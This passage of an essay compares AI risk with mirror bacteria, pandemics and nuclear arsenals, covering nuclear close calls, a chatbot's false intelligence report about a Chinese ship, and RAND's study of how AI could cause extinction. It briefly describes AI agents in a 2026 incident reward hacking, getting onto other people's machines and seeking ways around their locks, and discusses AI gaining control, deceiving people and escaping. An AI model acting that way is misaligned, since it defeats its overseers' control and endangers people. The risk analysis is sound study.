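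Outside the body, the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest them. Mirror bacteria would struggle to use some natural foods whose molecules have the wrong handedness, but simpler nutrients with no handedness are common. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They considered special antibiotics and mirror versions of the viruses that infect bacteria, but concluded that nobody could deploy them widely enough. John Glass, a synthetic biologist and co-author, told Scientific American (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that none of the group had thought of a countermeasure that would save the biosphere.

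Other scientists doubt this. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, argues in the same article that mirror bacteria would compete and survive poorly. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, says that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies and that several common antibiotics should work regardless of handedness. He expects drug-resistant germs to be far more dangerous, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* in BBC Science Focus. Researchers can test much of Perrin's case on isolated molecules, without building anything alive, and some organisations are offering grants for this work.

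Another objection is that concern about mirror life is premature. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, says that biologists are nowhere near making a mirror organism and that much of the discussion is speculative. A second expert Cara asked takes the threat "not at all" seriously, because nobody has come close to making one. But this is only a reason to expect the danger later, and a project is easiest to give up before anyone depends on it.

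Adamala and colleagues thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* gives the usual estimate as one to three decades, though George Church, a Harvard geneticist and one of the 38 co-authors, worries that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start work on them using published research. In March 2026, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to create mirror life was growing.

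Biologists have been unusually united since the warning. Kate Adamala, its lead author, said in 2025 that virtually everyone who had wanted to build mirror cells had agreed not to, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. ECOticias reported that UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a global moratorium and that two private funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, had said they would not pay for such work. The American policy of July 2026 bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms.

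Biologists agree less about the steps that lead to mirror bacteria, and they still disagree about whether to allow a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that assembles proteins. Some want one as a tool for making drugs, while others fear that it would remove the hardest obstacle to making a living mirror cell. No treaty specifically bans mirror bacteria.

Mirror bacteria could plausibly be worse than any flu strain, but that does not make research on them the most dangerous activity today. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports no known current attempt to make them. Another year therefore adds very little danger, and this will remain true if biologists keep to their agreement.

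### Why biologists could stop

Kelsey Piper, a journalist who had warned about AI for years, argued in Vox that the public fears biological research too little compared with AI. *Why we're scared of AI and not scared enough of bio risks* (2023) says that either technology might end civilisation, but that the prospect of deadlier pathogens met with "a big collective shrug". Many companies were building AI for a potentially enormous market, while only a few laboratories were doing the most dangerous pathogen work, so Piper thought the pathogen work should be much easier to shut down. Piper suspected that chance decides which dangers frighten people. The United States invaded two countries after attacks that killed 3,000 people, yet it did almost nothing to prevent another pandemic after Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans.

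Ridley (2023), in *Virology poses a far greater threat to the world than AI*, made a similar complaint later that year. Both writers had a strong case at the time. Nobody has settled whether Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident. If it did, virology research has already caused millions of deaths, whereas AI research is not known to have caused any. Since 2023, American policy has nearly reversed the imbalance Piper described. The US government now refuses to fund the most dangerous pathogen experiments, but nothing comparable stops a company from training a stronger AI model.

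Piper was right that funding explains much of the difference. Public agencies pay for a lot of virology, so an official can halt a project by withholding a grant. Private companies pay for frontier AI, and their business depends on it. The 2026 policy misses privately funded pathogen research for the same reason, and a similar policy for AI would miss almost the entire field.

Mirror bacteria were even easier to give up. Sebastian Oehm, who runs a company that works on mirror proteins and helped to write the warning, told BBC Science Focus that mirror bacteria are "not very useful, but very dangerous", whereas the mirror molecules that might become drugs are useful and fairly safe. Biologists could therefore ban the organism and keep most of the benefit. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which already existed and gave their owners a military advantage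 when scientists raised the alarm. AI developers cannot separate use from danger as easily, because the same general ability that makes a model valuable to a scientist would also make it dangerous.

Many more groups could attempt risky virology than actually do, since the United States alone had 1,362 laboratories at the second-highest biosafety level in 2008. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of expensive chips, which only a few companies have. This should make AI research easier to police than virology, if governments want to police it. The scarcity of chips doesn't help once a developer has published a finished model, because anyone with suitable computers can then run it.

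A contagious virus spreads through people who don't know they carry it, without electricity or further help from the laboratory, so there is nothing to switch off. An AI model needs computers and power, so people can in principle switch it off, although the agents in the Hugging Face incident show that a model can get onto other people's machines. But a virus doesn't plan against the people trying to contain it, as an AI model might.

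The three biological pauses also differ in how much scientists had to give up. The voluntary pause that began in early 2012 lasted about a year. The funding pause of 2014 lasted about three years because the government controlled the money. The agreement on mirror bacteria may last much longer, since hardly anyone loses by it. AI developers would have to give up far more to pause frontier work, and Anthropic and OpenAI have so far only briefly halted particular projects. Biologists have shown that researchers can hold back, but their example gives little reason to expect AI companies to do so without a law that also binds their rivals.

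### AI and biological weapons

AI adds to biological risk if it helps someone make a biological weapon. Until now, few people have had both the skill and the desire to do so. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Amodei's worry that AI will change this by giving expertise to "malicious (but otherwise average) people".

An example with invented numbers shows why the gap matters so much. Suppose 10,000 people could make a pandemic virus and one person in ten million would try. The expected number of attackers would be 0.001. If AI gave the same ability to 100 million people, the expected number would be 10. The rule of attributing to AI only the increase in probability it causes would assign nearly all of that danger to AI.

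The evidence that models can spread such expertise is suggestive but incomplete. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* reports that several frontier models outperformed human virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. The research group Epoch AI thought this result gave special credibility to the claim that models at the time could substantially help amateurs, because the test covers know-how that people usually learn by working in a lab. Developers have since released much stronger models.

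Carrying out an attack is still harder than answering questions, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment, patience and secrecy, which a written test doesn't measure. Transformer stresses that the most serious warnings rest on limited evidence, since nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled attack on the scale Amodei fears.

Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* adds that biological weapons are rare partly because they are bad weapons. Nobody can aim a contagious virus or control when it spreads, and a vaccination programme to protect one's own side is hard to hide. Most people who want to do harm will achieve more with a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack. This is a good reason to expect few attacks from states and ordinary terrorists, even if AI makes such weapons easier to build. It is much less reassuring about the rare person Amodei has in mind, who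 wants to kill as many people as possible and does not care who they are.

Governments can still act when someone tries to turn a design into a physical thing. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, and AI could help them. The 2025 executive order required officials to revise or replace the American rules for this screening. Screening would help against attackers who had to buy the DNA, whichever AI model they had used for advice, but not against a state that could make its own.

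## Nuclear arsenals

Nine governments already own weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people in a day, whereas nobody has yet built a superintelligence or a mirror bacterium. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that these states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for possible use, and 4,012 of those were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles kept on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use grew by about 130 in 2025.

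Many people consider nuclear weapons clearly more dangerous than AI because the weapons already exist, they have destroyed two cities, and armed forces have nearly used them by mistake. Axios quotes Yann LeCun as saying AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". How much less likely it would have to be for nuclear war to be the greater danger depends on how many people a nuclear war would kill. Scientists' models differ on that number by more than a factor of ten.

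### Deaths from blast and from famine

In a large nuclear war, most of the dead might be people who lived far from any explosion. Burning cities would give off black soot, and the heat of the fires could lift it into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. There it would block sunlight for years, cooling the ground, shortening growing seasons and causing harvests to fail.

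Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues modeled these steps in *Nature Food* in 2022. They simulated the climate effects of six different amounts of soot, used the results to model crops and fisheries, and estimated how many people would starve by the end of the second year.

| War | Warheads used | Soot | Direct deaths | Famine deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 100 | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
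| India and Pakistan, largest case | 500 | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Some of the assumptions raise the estimated famine toll and others lower it. Xia and colleagues assume that countries stop trading food, which raises the toll. They also assume that each country shares out its food so that as many people as possible get just enough, which lowers the toll but which few governments would manage after a nuclear war. Two of the modelled wars are large relative to today's arsenals. The war between the United States and Russia uses more warheads than all nine nuclear states have deployed, and India and Pakistan, which fight the other, have fewer than 400 between them.

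The main dispute is over how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the smallest of these wars, starting with the fireballs and the fires. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the usual figure, but most of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain removes it. They found no nuclear winter. When they instead placed 5 million tonnes high in the atmosphere, the climate in their model changed about as much as in Robock's earlier work, so the two groups roughly agree on the effect of soot at that height. Robock and two colleagues replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled a suburb with too little fuel in it and had stopped the fire simulation after 40 minutes.

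Both groups have a stake in the answer, since Los Alamos still designs nuclear weapons and Robock campaigns against them. Observations of wildfire smoke give Robock some support. In 2017, smoke from forest fires in British Columbia reached the stratosphere, and the Sun's heat then lifted it several kilometres higher. But this evidence comes from forests, and nobody has measured how much soot a burning modern city of concrete and steel would send up.

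The disagreement greatly affects the ranking. With famine, the war between the United States and Russia would kill about 5.7 billion people, so a 0.12% chance of it each year would equal tobacco's 7 million annual deaths in expectation. Without famine, it would kill 360 million, and the yearly chance would have to be 1.9%.

LeCun's comparison also depends on whether the war causes famine. An AI catastrophe that killed all 8.2 billion people would have fewer expected deaths than the war with famine if it were a third less likely, but it would have to be more than 20 times less likely to have fewer than the war without famine. Even with famine, a billion or more people survive in the model, so nuclear arsenals rank higher by expected deaths than by the chance of extinction.

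### A false alarm and a cornered submarine

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and Soviet leaders were expecting the worst from the United States. Petrov's job was to pass warnings to commanders, who would have had only minutes to respond.

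Petrov reported a malfunction because he thought that the United States would not begin a war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He later said he had put the odds that the attack was real at about even. Investigators found that a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

The other case, which involved no faulty machine, occurred on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of this signal, but the crew never received it. They had lost contact with Moscow, their batteries were running down, and the heat and bad air on board were close to unbearable. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo.

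Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have started and ordered his crew to ready the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, happened to be on the same boat and talked him out of it. Veterans disagree about how close Savitsky came to firing, and Arkhipov's version differs from Orlov's in important details.

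In each of these incidents, the safeguard was one man's judgement, and another officer might have judged differently. A different decision might still not have led to war. Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors might also have waited for the radar. One torpedo would not necessarily have started a general war. People can also fail to act on a real alarm, as when the staff on call at OpenAI in June 2026 let a test continue after an alert that turned out to be real.

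The absence of a nuclear war is weak evidence about how likely one is. If the chance had been a constant 1% a year since 1945, the world would have had a 44% chance of avoiding one for the next 81 years (0.99^81). At 5% a year, that chance would have been under 2%. The record is therefore strong evidence against an annual risk of 5% but hardly any evidence against 1%. Forecasters who have tried to make better estimates have had to rely largely on judgement.

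### Where bombs and AI differ

People who consider AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons point out that a warhead needs a human decision to be used, does not improve itself, is not for sale and can be counted by inspectors.

The need for a human decision is the most important of these differences. A warhead has no aims and, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, cannot look for a way around its locks. There are exceptions to the need for a human decision. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina, and one of its hydrogen bombs completed most of its arming steps before hitting the ground. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to order retaliation if an attack destroyed its leadership, although most accounts say that a crew in a bunker still had to approve the launch.

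Governments might also give up human control on purpose. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) examines how AI could make nuclear threats more effective. The traditional argument is that an enemy may doubt that a president would retaliate but has less reason to doubt that a machine would. A state convinced by this argument would have a motive to automate its launches. Human control is also reassuring only if the people deciding are calm and well informed, and Savitsky was not.

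Nuclear weapons don't improve themselves, and people improve them slowly. Kristensen and Korda report that America's new Sentinel missile is at least four years late and Russia's Sarmat more than eight. A government watching a rival's arsenal usually has years to respond. If METR is right about the pace of progress at Anthropic, a government watching a rival's AI has much less time. This difference makes the danger from AI harder to keep up with, though it doesn't make AI more dangerous today.

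The argument about profit is much weaker. No company sells warheads on an open market, but contractors make money from building the missiles and submarines that carry them. Kristensen and Korda note that Sentinel will cost about 81% more than planned, partly because contractors performed poorly, and that the programme went ahead after officials dismissed apparently workable and possibly much cheaper options. Commercial interests can therefore keep a dangerous programme going. Still, a missile maker has only a handful of possible customers and earns nothing extra when someone fires the missile, whereas an AI company earns more as more people use its model and hand more work over to it.

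Inspectors can examine missiles, and American and Russian inspectors did so for years. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, which also ended the official figures produced under it. Britain no longer publishes the size of its stockpile. In March an American commander said that Russia had about 4,600 warheads in its stockpile, while Kristensen and Korda think the number is closer to 4,400. Outsiders can still estimate the number of warheads to within a few hundred, but with less help from governments than before.

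Inspectors could monitor the training of frontier models at least roughly, because satellites can see the buildings that house the chips. Finished models are much harder to count than warheads, because anyone who steals one can copy it. A thief who stole a complete warhead design would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is difficult to make and which inspectors can look for.

### Weapons research and weapons held ready

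Nuclear danger today comes mostly from weapons that armed forces hold ready for use, which corresponds to deployment in AI, and research adds comparatively little. Closing every weapons laboratory would leave all 12,187 warheads in existence. Only North Korea has carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1998, and the other nuclear states rely on computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Taking the alert warheads off their missiles would probably reduce the risk of an accidental war far more than pausing weapons research for a year.

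AI is nearly the opposite case, since Hubinger and METR think current models pose little risk of catastrophe, and the danger Coxon fears would come mostly from later ones. Keeping nuclear arsenals for a year could therefore be more dangerous than using today's AI for a year, even if a year of AI research is more dangerous than a year of nuclear research. The comparison between the two kinds of research supports Coxon if he means research alone, but it doesn't show that AI research is more dangerous than holding a nuclear arsenal.

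Governments bear much of the blame for the danger nuclear arsenals posed at their peak in 1986, although the bomb also began as research. Without the physicists of the Manhattan Project, there would have been no arsenal, at least for some years, but they produced only a few bombs. Governments then spent four decades building up to about 70,000 warheads, and each expansion required new factories, budgets and decisions.

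AI developers would find it harder to shift the blame in this way, because much less separates a finished model from its use. Once a company has trained a model, it can run thousands of copies on computers it already has. If people lose control of a system during training or testing, the responsibility falls on research. Responsibility for misuse more closely follows the nuclear pattern.

The nuclear record also gives some grounds for hope about misuse. Governments have cut the number of warheads by more than 80% since 1986 even though they still know how to make them, so a danger can be reduced after the research is complete. This would offer little reassurance about a superintelligence that resisted efforts to reduce the danger.

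### AI in nuclear decisions

AI could make nuclear war more likely even if no one connects it to a missile. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in October, Slovic and Lin (2026) respond to Coxon's warning with a more immediate one. They argue that existing systems could cause a nuclear war while people are still nominally in charge, by hurrying leaders, flooding them with information and exploiting known weaknesses in human judgement.

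One of these weaknesses is psychic numbing, in which people's concern fails to grow with the number of victims. Slovic and Lin describe a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States could win. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and save American troops. Among participants told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the ground war, and support was only slightly lower, at 27.6%, among those told that it would kill 2 million.

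When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for carrying out one of the two rose to 40%, because killing 100,000 people looked like the moderate choice. The survey gave everyone casualty figures, so Slovic and Lin conclude that making AI more accurate would not be enough to prevent bad decisions.

The survey supports that conclusion, but it tested how people react to numbers, not to AI, so it can't show how much AI adds to the danger. It does suggest that which options a leader is given matters as much as the facts. If a staff officer asks a model to list options, the model will help determine which ones the leader sees.

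Kristensen and Korda say that AI already contributes to many nuclear command systems. Secrecy makes the details uncertain, but they report that AI is generally assumed to be used mainly for maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, not for launch authority, targeting or crisis advice. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Futurism quotes a senior American official who says that the Trump administration also supports human control. It also quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group on nuclear and other security risks, who could find no standing Pentagon guidance on whether or how AI should be used in nuclear command.

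Experiments with AI models are not yet a good guide to what would happen in a crisis. The researcher Kenneth Payne had models play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear confrontations, where accidents occasionally changed a player's move. A critical post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that these accidents could only make a move more aggressive, and that they began only once a game had reached the nuclear threshold. They therefore pushed the games towards all-out war regardless of which moves the models chose.

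AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war "anytime soon". That is compatible with what Slovic and Lin fear, because in their account people start the war.

### The Chinese ship

An incident in the spring of 2026 shows how AI can mislead people who remain in charge. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Ten days later, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an article in The Intercept, used CNN's account of the events and made the incident part of the argument about extinction.

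During the American war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the cargo list of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot apparently combined public information with classified intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which looked like any other and circulated through the military.

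Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Officials called off the operation after they checked the underlying intelligence and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

CNN had four anonymous sources. Two described the boarding party and two described the aircraft, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying. It also did not say where the ship was going, The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes. The Pentagon and the commands involved did not comment when reporters asked. Three Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to examine the case, but IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military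 AI failures* (2026) shows that their letter relies on the press reports and adds no evidence.

It is therefore reasonable to believe that a false report written with AI set off preparations to board the ship. The claim that this nearly caused a war is one unnamed person's opinion. Biddle goes further and writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required the boarding to go ahead, China to respond with force, the fighting to become a nuclear war, and the war to kill everyone. None of the reports mentions either side readying a nuclear weapon, and the only nuclear material in the story was the cargo that the chatbot got wrong.

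The military has made similar mistakes without AI. In November 1979, data from an exercise simulating a Soviet attack entered the American warning system's live computers, and several command posts saw what looked like a real assault. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. In both 1979 and 2026, people received false information in a format they were used to trusting, and someone prevented the worst consequences by checking the original data.

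AI makes such mistakes easier to produce. One analyst can now write a convincing report in minutes, and the Pentagon plans to give AI models to three million military and civilian staff. Schuler notes that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for checking the models' output. If the number of reports grows faster than the number of people who can verify them, officials will catch a smaller share of the errors.

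### A new danger or a change to old ones

In the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), Angela Kellett concludes that AI changes the speed, scale and complexity of existing risks and how they interact, rather than simply introducing a new category of risk. She bases this on 18 months of meetings with specialists in nuclear weapons, biology, cyberattacks and military AI. Kellett, who began her career in nuclear non-proliferation, thinks that AI has "supercharged" the nuclear threat, but doesn't estimate by how much.

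The ship incident fits this description well. But the project's purpose was to study how AI changes existing dangers, so this finding is unsurprising. Kellett's word "simply" also allows for a new danger, such as the AI adversary that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia is 1% a year, and that AI raises it to 1.2%. Under the rule of attributing to AI only the increase it causes, AI would account for the extra 0.2 percentage points. That would mean about 11 million expected deaths a year if the famine models are right, which is more than tobacco causes, and about 720,000 if only direct deaths count. Nearly all of the added danger would come from armed forces using finished models, so slowing AI research would do little to reduce it in the short run. Rules about who may use AI in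 a crisis, and who must check its work before anyone acts on it, would reduce the danger more.

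## Could AI kill everyone? The RAND study of 2025

Even the deadliest nuclear war in the famine models leaves at least a billion people alive. Anyone who thinks AI could cause human extinction therefore has to explain what would happen to the survivors, and Gary Marcus complains that nobody has done so convincingly. In May 2025 RAND, known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published a study called *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

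Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. The death of billions or the collapse of society did not count as extinction.

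The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, calls the study a war game. Vermeer's account makes it sound more like a feasibility study, in which the team worked out what it would take for nuclear war, engineered pathogens or climate change to kill the last survivors. The word "conclusively" makes their hypothesis easy to defend, since hardly any claim about a future technology is conclusive.

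### What would leave survivors

Nuclear war turned out to be the least likely of the three routes to kill everyone. Even an AI that could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads could not target everyone. Fires in the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. The report found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, a forum post, reaches a similar conclusion but says it applies only to present arsenals. Governments could rebuild their arsenals to 1986 levels.

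For a pathogen, the number of survivors depends on how many people it reaches as well as on how deadly it is:

survivors = N × (1 − a × f)

N is the world population of 8.2 billion, a is the share of people infected, and f is the share of those infected who die. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

| Share infected | Share of those infected who die | Survivors |
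|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 82 million |
| 100% | 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9% | 100% | 8.2 million |
| 99.9999% | 100% | 8,200 |

The team thought that engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they infected. But if one person in a thousand avoids infection, 8.2 million people survive, however deadly the disease is. Communities would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening, and an attacker would have to find another way to reach them. The team could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

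Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Scientific American, a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly plastic output, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Isolation would not help, since everyone shares the same atmosphere. The main obstacle is that someone would have to run a chemical industry on that scale without inspectors noticing or governments stopping it.

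RAND considers this route the most capable of killing everyone, and the report calls it "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". But AI's contribution is less clear here than for any other route, and the report says that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect".

Considering each method separately probably makes extinction look harder to cause than it is. As The Sociable notes, the report says a capable adversary might combine several methods, so a pathogen would not have to be as lethal. A much smaller population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so a few thousand survivors might not be enough to prevent extinction.

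### The four abilities an AI would need

RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes: the aim of doing so, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without people. Vermeer still thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

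Running without people looks like the hardest requirement at present. An AI needs power stations, data centres and spare parts, and the workers who provide them would be among the dead. Robots could change this, and another RAND paper warns that millions of them might be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. But robots that can hurt people are still a long way from being able to repair an electricity grid and make new chips.

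As for control over physical systems, the agents in the laboratory incidents of 2026 broke into websites and databases, not factories.

RAND's finding about the first ability is more doubtful. RAND says extinction would not be plausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". For the climate route, it argues that nobody could release so much gas by accident, because they would have to hide the work from human observers. But this assumes that the observers could still stop it. AI systems that had already taken power would not need to hide the work, and people could then die as a side effect, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's example of an Earth overheated by factories.

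*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, makes loss of control its main objection. It argues that conquerors seldom kill everybody in the territory they want, and gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The bombing killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's 9 million, and the country then surrendered. This figure excludes soldiers killed in the preceding days of fighting, but even several times as many deaths would be far below 1%. The Observatory argues that once an AI had control, it could kill everyone by whatever means it chose and take as long as it liked.

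One reader objected that this changes the question, since RAND had asked about extinction, not conquest. That is true, but the criticism of RAND still weakens its conclusion. Most of the obstacles RAND found are things people would do to protect themselves, such as isolating, inspecting factories and guarding missiles. A population that had lost control might be unable to do any of them. However, the Observatory does not show that an AI could take control so easily. The bombers that attacked Rotterdam belonged to an army that had already invaded, and an AI would first have to acquire a comparable force.

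### Five classes of extinction

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who later left his field for AI safety, sort possible catastrophes by who, if anyone, intends to kill. The five classes are no one, a state, an institution, an individual or small group, and an AI. A scenario that fits more than one class goes in the first of them. Critch and Tsimerman illustrate each class with a story.

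| Who intends to kill | What happens | How people die |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy and elections | Farmland goes to machines, and people starve |
| States | Armed forces program drone fleets to retaliate automatically | Small border violations escalate into a world war |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments | A cornered company releases pathogens |
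| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse an attack in simulated worlds | They carry it out |
| AI | A social media system obtains a more general AI and takes over the internet | War, then the extermination of the survivors |

In the first three stories, nobody sets out to kill everyone. The states want to defeat their enemies, and the company wants something to bargain with. RAND's requirement that someone aim at extinction would exclude all three. The first story has no decisive attack, and each step, such as granting rights to robots that seem to have feelings, looks reasonable to many people at the time.

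Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who studies AI, calls such gradual dangers "accumulative". The Debrief's *Navigating humanity's greatest challenge yet* reports her argument that smaller harms could slowly weaken a society until a crisis causes an irreversible collapse. She sees no inherent reason to consider this less likely than a single decisive event.

The classification is exhaustive, as Critch and Tsimerman claim, but only because every killing is either intended or not and they list everyone who might intend it. It doesn't show how likely any class is. Their stories also meet a lower standard than RAND's, since they define "omnicide" as killing all or almost all humans. The drone war kills "almost all" and the company's pathogens kill "most", and RAND would not count either as extinction. The first story would be more convincing if it took a century. At the speed they give it, it is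 hard to believe, because people who still owned the farms and armies in 2029 would have to give up both within a few years.

All five stories begin with AI systems already at work in homes, companies or armed forces. They place much more of the danger in deployment than *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose fictional AI escapes before release. Better alignment would help most in the last class, but it would do little about the terrorists or the drone war, because an obedient AI could be used in either. Slowing the whole field might help in every class. According to Gowers, Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI would probably do more for safety than a better mathematical theory, especially in the short term.

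### Weapons nobody has thought of

The Existential Risk Observatory also objects that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. RAND's team was trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than themselves. Someone in 1900 listing ways to destroy a city would have missed nuclear fission, which nobody discovered until 1938.

Another reader of the Observatory's reply asked for one concrete strategy that RAND had missed. The reply's defenders can answer that no human could name a method that is beyond human invention. This argument is logically sound, but no evidence could ever count against it.

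Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none about earlier ones. The three founded an AI company, so they have an interest in the answer. They are criticising the book's account of what AI will want, but their complaint applies even better to the idea that AI might kill with an unknown weapon.

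However, nobody can test the opposite claim either, because no experiment could rule out undiscovered ways to kill everyone. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" in *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). He suspects that AI companies like these arguments because they help with recruitment, though that would not make the arguments wrong. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, describes deep uncertainty and problems of method in the study of extinction generally, not just extinction caused by AI.

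Some of RAND's reasoning also applies to unknown weapons. To kill everyone, any weapon would have to reach people on islands, in mountains and in sealed shelters, or work so fast or so quietly that nobody has time to hide. The physicists who studied whether a bomb could ignite the air had a stronger argument, because they found a limit on heat that held for any bomb they could build. RAND's reasoning rules out much less, but it means that a new weapon, however clever, would not necessarily kill everyone.

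Researchers can also test for the four abilities one at a time, long before any system has them all. They can measure how well a model persuades people, which machines it can control, and how long a data centre can run without staff. Barnett and colleagues consider risks with precedents in existing systems, such as reward hacking, the most plausible. The attack on Hugging Face the following summer was a case of reward hacking.

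RAND gives no probability of extinction, and Vermeer doubts the value of forecasts that do. RAND's finding that extinction would be very hard to bring about is consistent with a chance of one in a million or one in a hundred, so it does not settle whether AI is more dangerous than tobacco.

### Counting the same deaths twice

All three of RAND's routes involve dangers that exist without AI. Vermeer concludes that we "don't need AI's help to destroy ourselves", and he recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic monitoring. This is sensible advice, but the overlap with existing dangers makes it harder to say how much of the risk comes from AI.

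RAND's earlier assessment of global catastrophes for the US Department of Homeland Security (RAND, 2024) covers six separate hazards: AI, severe pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets. A pandemic that someone used AI to start fits under both AI and pandemics. Benthall would call the virus the hazard, whereas Critch and Tsimerman would classify the attack by who intended it.

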